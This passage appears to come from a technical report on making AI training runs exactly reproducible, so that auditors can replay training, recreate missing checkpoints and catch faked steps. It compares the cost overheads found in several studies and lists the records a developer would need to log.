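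Replaying training exactly takes far less extra computation when the results only have to match on the same type of hardware. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 steps of fine-tuning exactly, on models with 7 billion to 14 billion weights, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest fixed. Their system is meant to catch a contractor who skips or fakes training steps, but its replays would also recreate missing checkpoints. For the 7-billion-weight model, repeatable training took 13% to 50% longer, depending on the length of the training sequences. Nearly all of the extra time came from deterministic operations, while recording and hashing added less than 1%.

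In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record a short fingerprint of the weights and data at every step and replay only a random sample of steps. Their system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11% in a reference run with 2 billion weights. An auditor could compare a recreated checkpoint with the fingerprint from the same step, even if nobody had saved the original weights.

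| Work | Largest test | Increase in training time | Hardware for an exact replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.6B weights, 400B tokens of pretraining | 5.2 times as long, or 6.7 with hashes | NVIDIA GPUs, Apple chips and ordinary processors |
| Xia and colleagues | 14B weights, 300 steps of fine-tuning | 13% to 50% for a 7B model | same GPU type and software |
| Liu and Sharma | 2B weights | at most 19% | — |

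Large developers may already have most of what they need to recreate missing checkpoints. Qiang and colleagues write that companies are increasingly making deterministic training standard because it helps them diagnose faults. The deterministic version of a widely used attention program can be up to 37.9% slower in the backward pass, and their improved scheduling makes the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast. *DeepSeek-V4* reports deterministic operations throughout pretraining and post-training with "minimal performance overhead", but gives no figure for the whole run.

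Dating behavioral transitions would be a poor reason to accept a large slowdown from deterministic training. If determinism made the $83 million trillion-parameter run 13% more expensive, it would add about $11 million, whereas archiving the weights every 50 steps would cost $76,000 a year. If a developer already trains deterministically for debugging, exact replay adds little expense beyond storing occasional full training states and the logs.

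Reinforcement learning is harder to replay because the model generates its own training examples. A single different token can change the rest of a response, its reward and the next update. The software that generates responses can also give different results depending on how many requests it handles at once. Preventing this variation slows the software down, but *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the SGLang team reduced the slowdown to about 34% and worked with another project to make reinforcement learning fully reproducible.

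If the developer logged the responses and their rewards during training, an auditor could replay only the weight updates, which would still have to be deterministic. Logging would be especially useful for tasks involving websites or other outside systems that may have changed since training.

### What the developer would need to log

An auditor who wants the option of an exact replay should ask for these records before training starts:

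- **Full training states** at regular intervals, including the optimizer's averages at their original precision and the exact position in the data.
- **The training text and its order**, with the code that builds each batch. A list of documents isn't enough if the software shuffles, cuts or joins them.
- **The software environment**, including the training code, library versions, drivers and compiler settings.
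- **The hardware layout**, meaning the type and number of GPUs and how they divided each batch.
- **Every intervention**, such as a restart, a skipped batch or a change to the learning rate. Open-1B's software skipped ten updates after two unusual batches, and a replay that applied them would diverge.
- **A hash of the full state at every step.** For 143,000 steps, 32-byte hashes take up less than 5 megabytes. If a replay fails, the auditor can find the first step that differs.
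- **Responses and rewards** for reinforcement learning, plus the exact version of any model that graded the responses.

The auditor should also ask the developer to replay a short segment while training is still under way, because a missing setting is much easier to find while the original machines and staff are available. Years later, the GPUs may be gone, and *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that even a correct calculation may not match bit for bit on different hardware. That paper's method reproduces NVIDIA matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor, which could eventually help, but a training step also includes many other operations.
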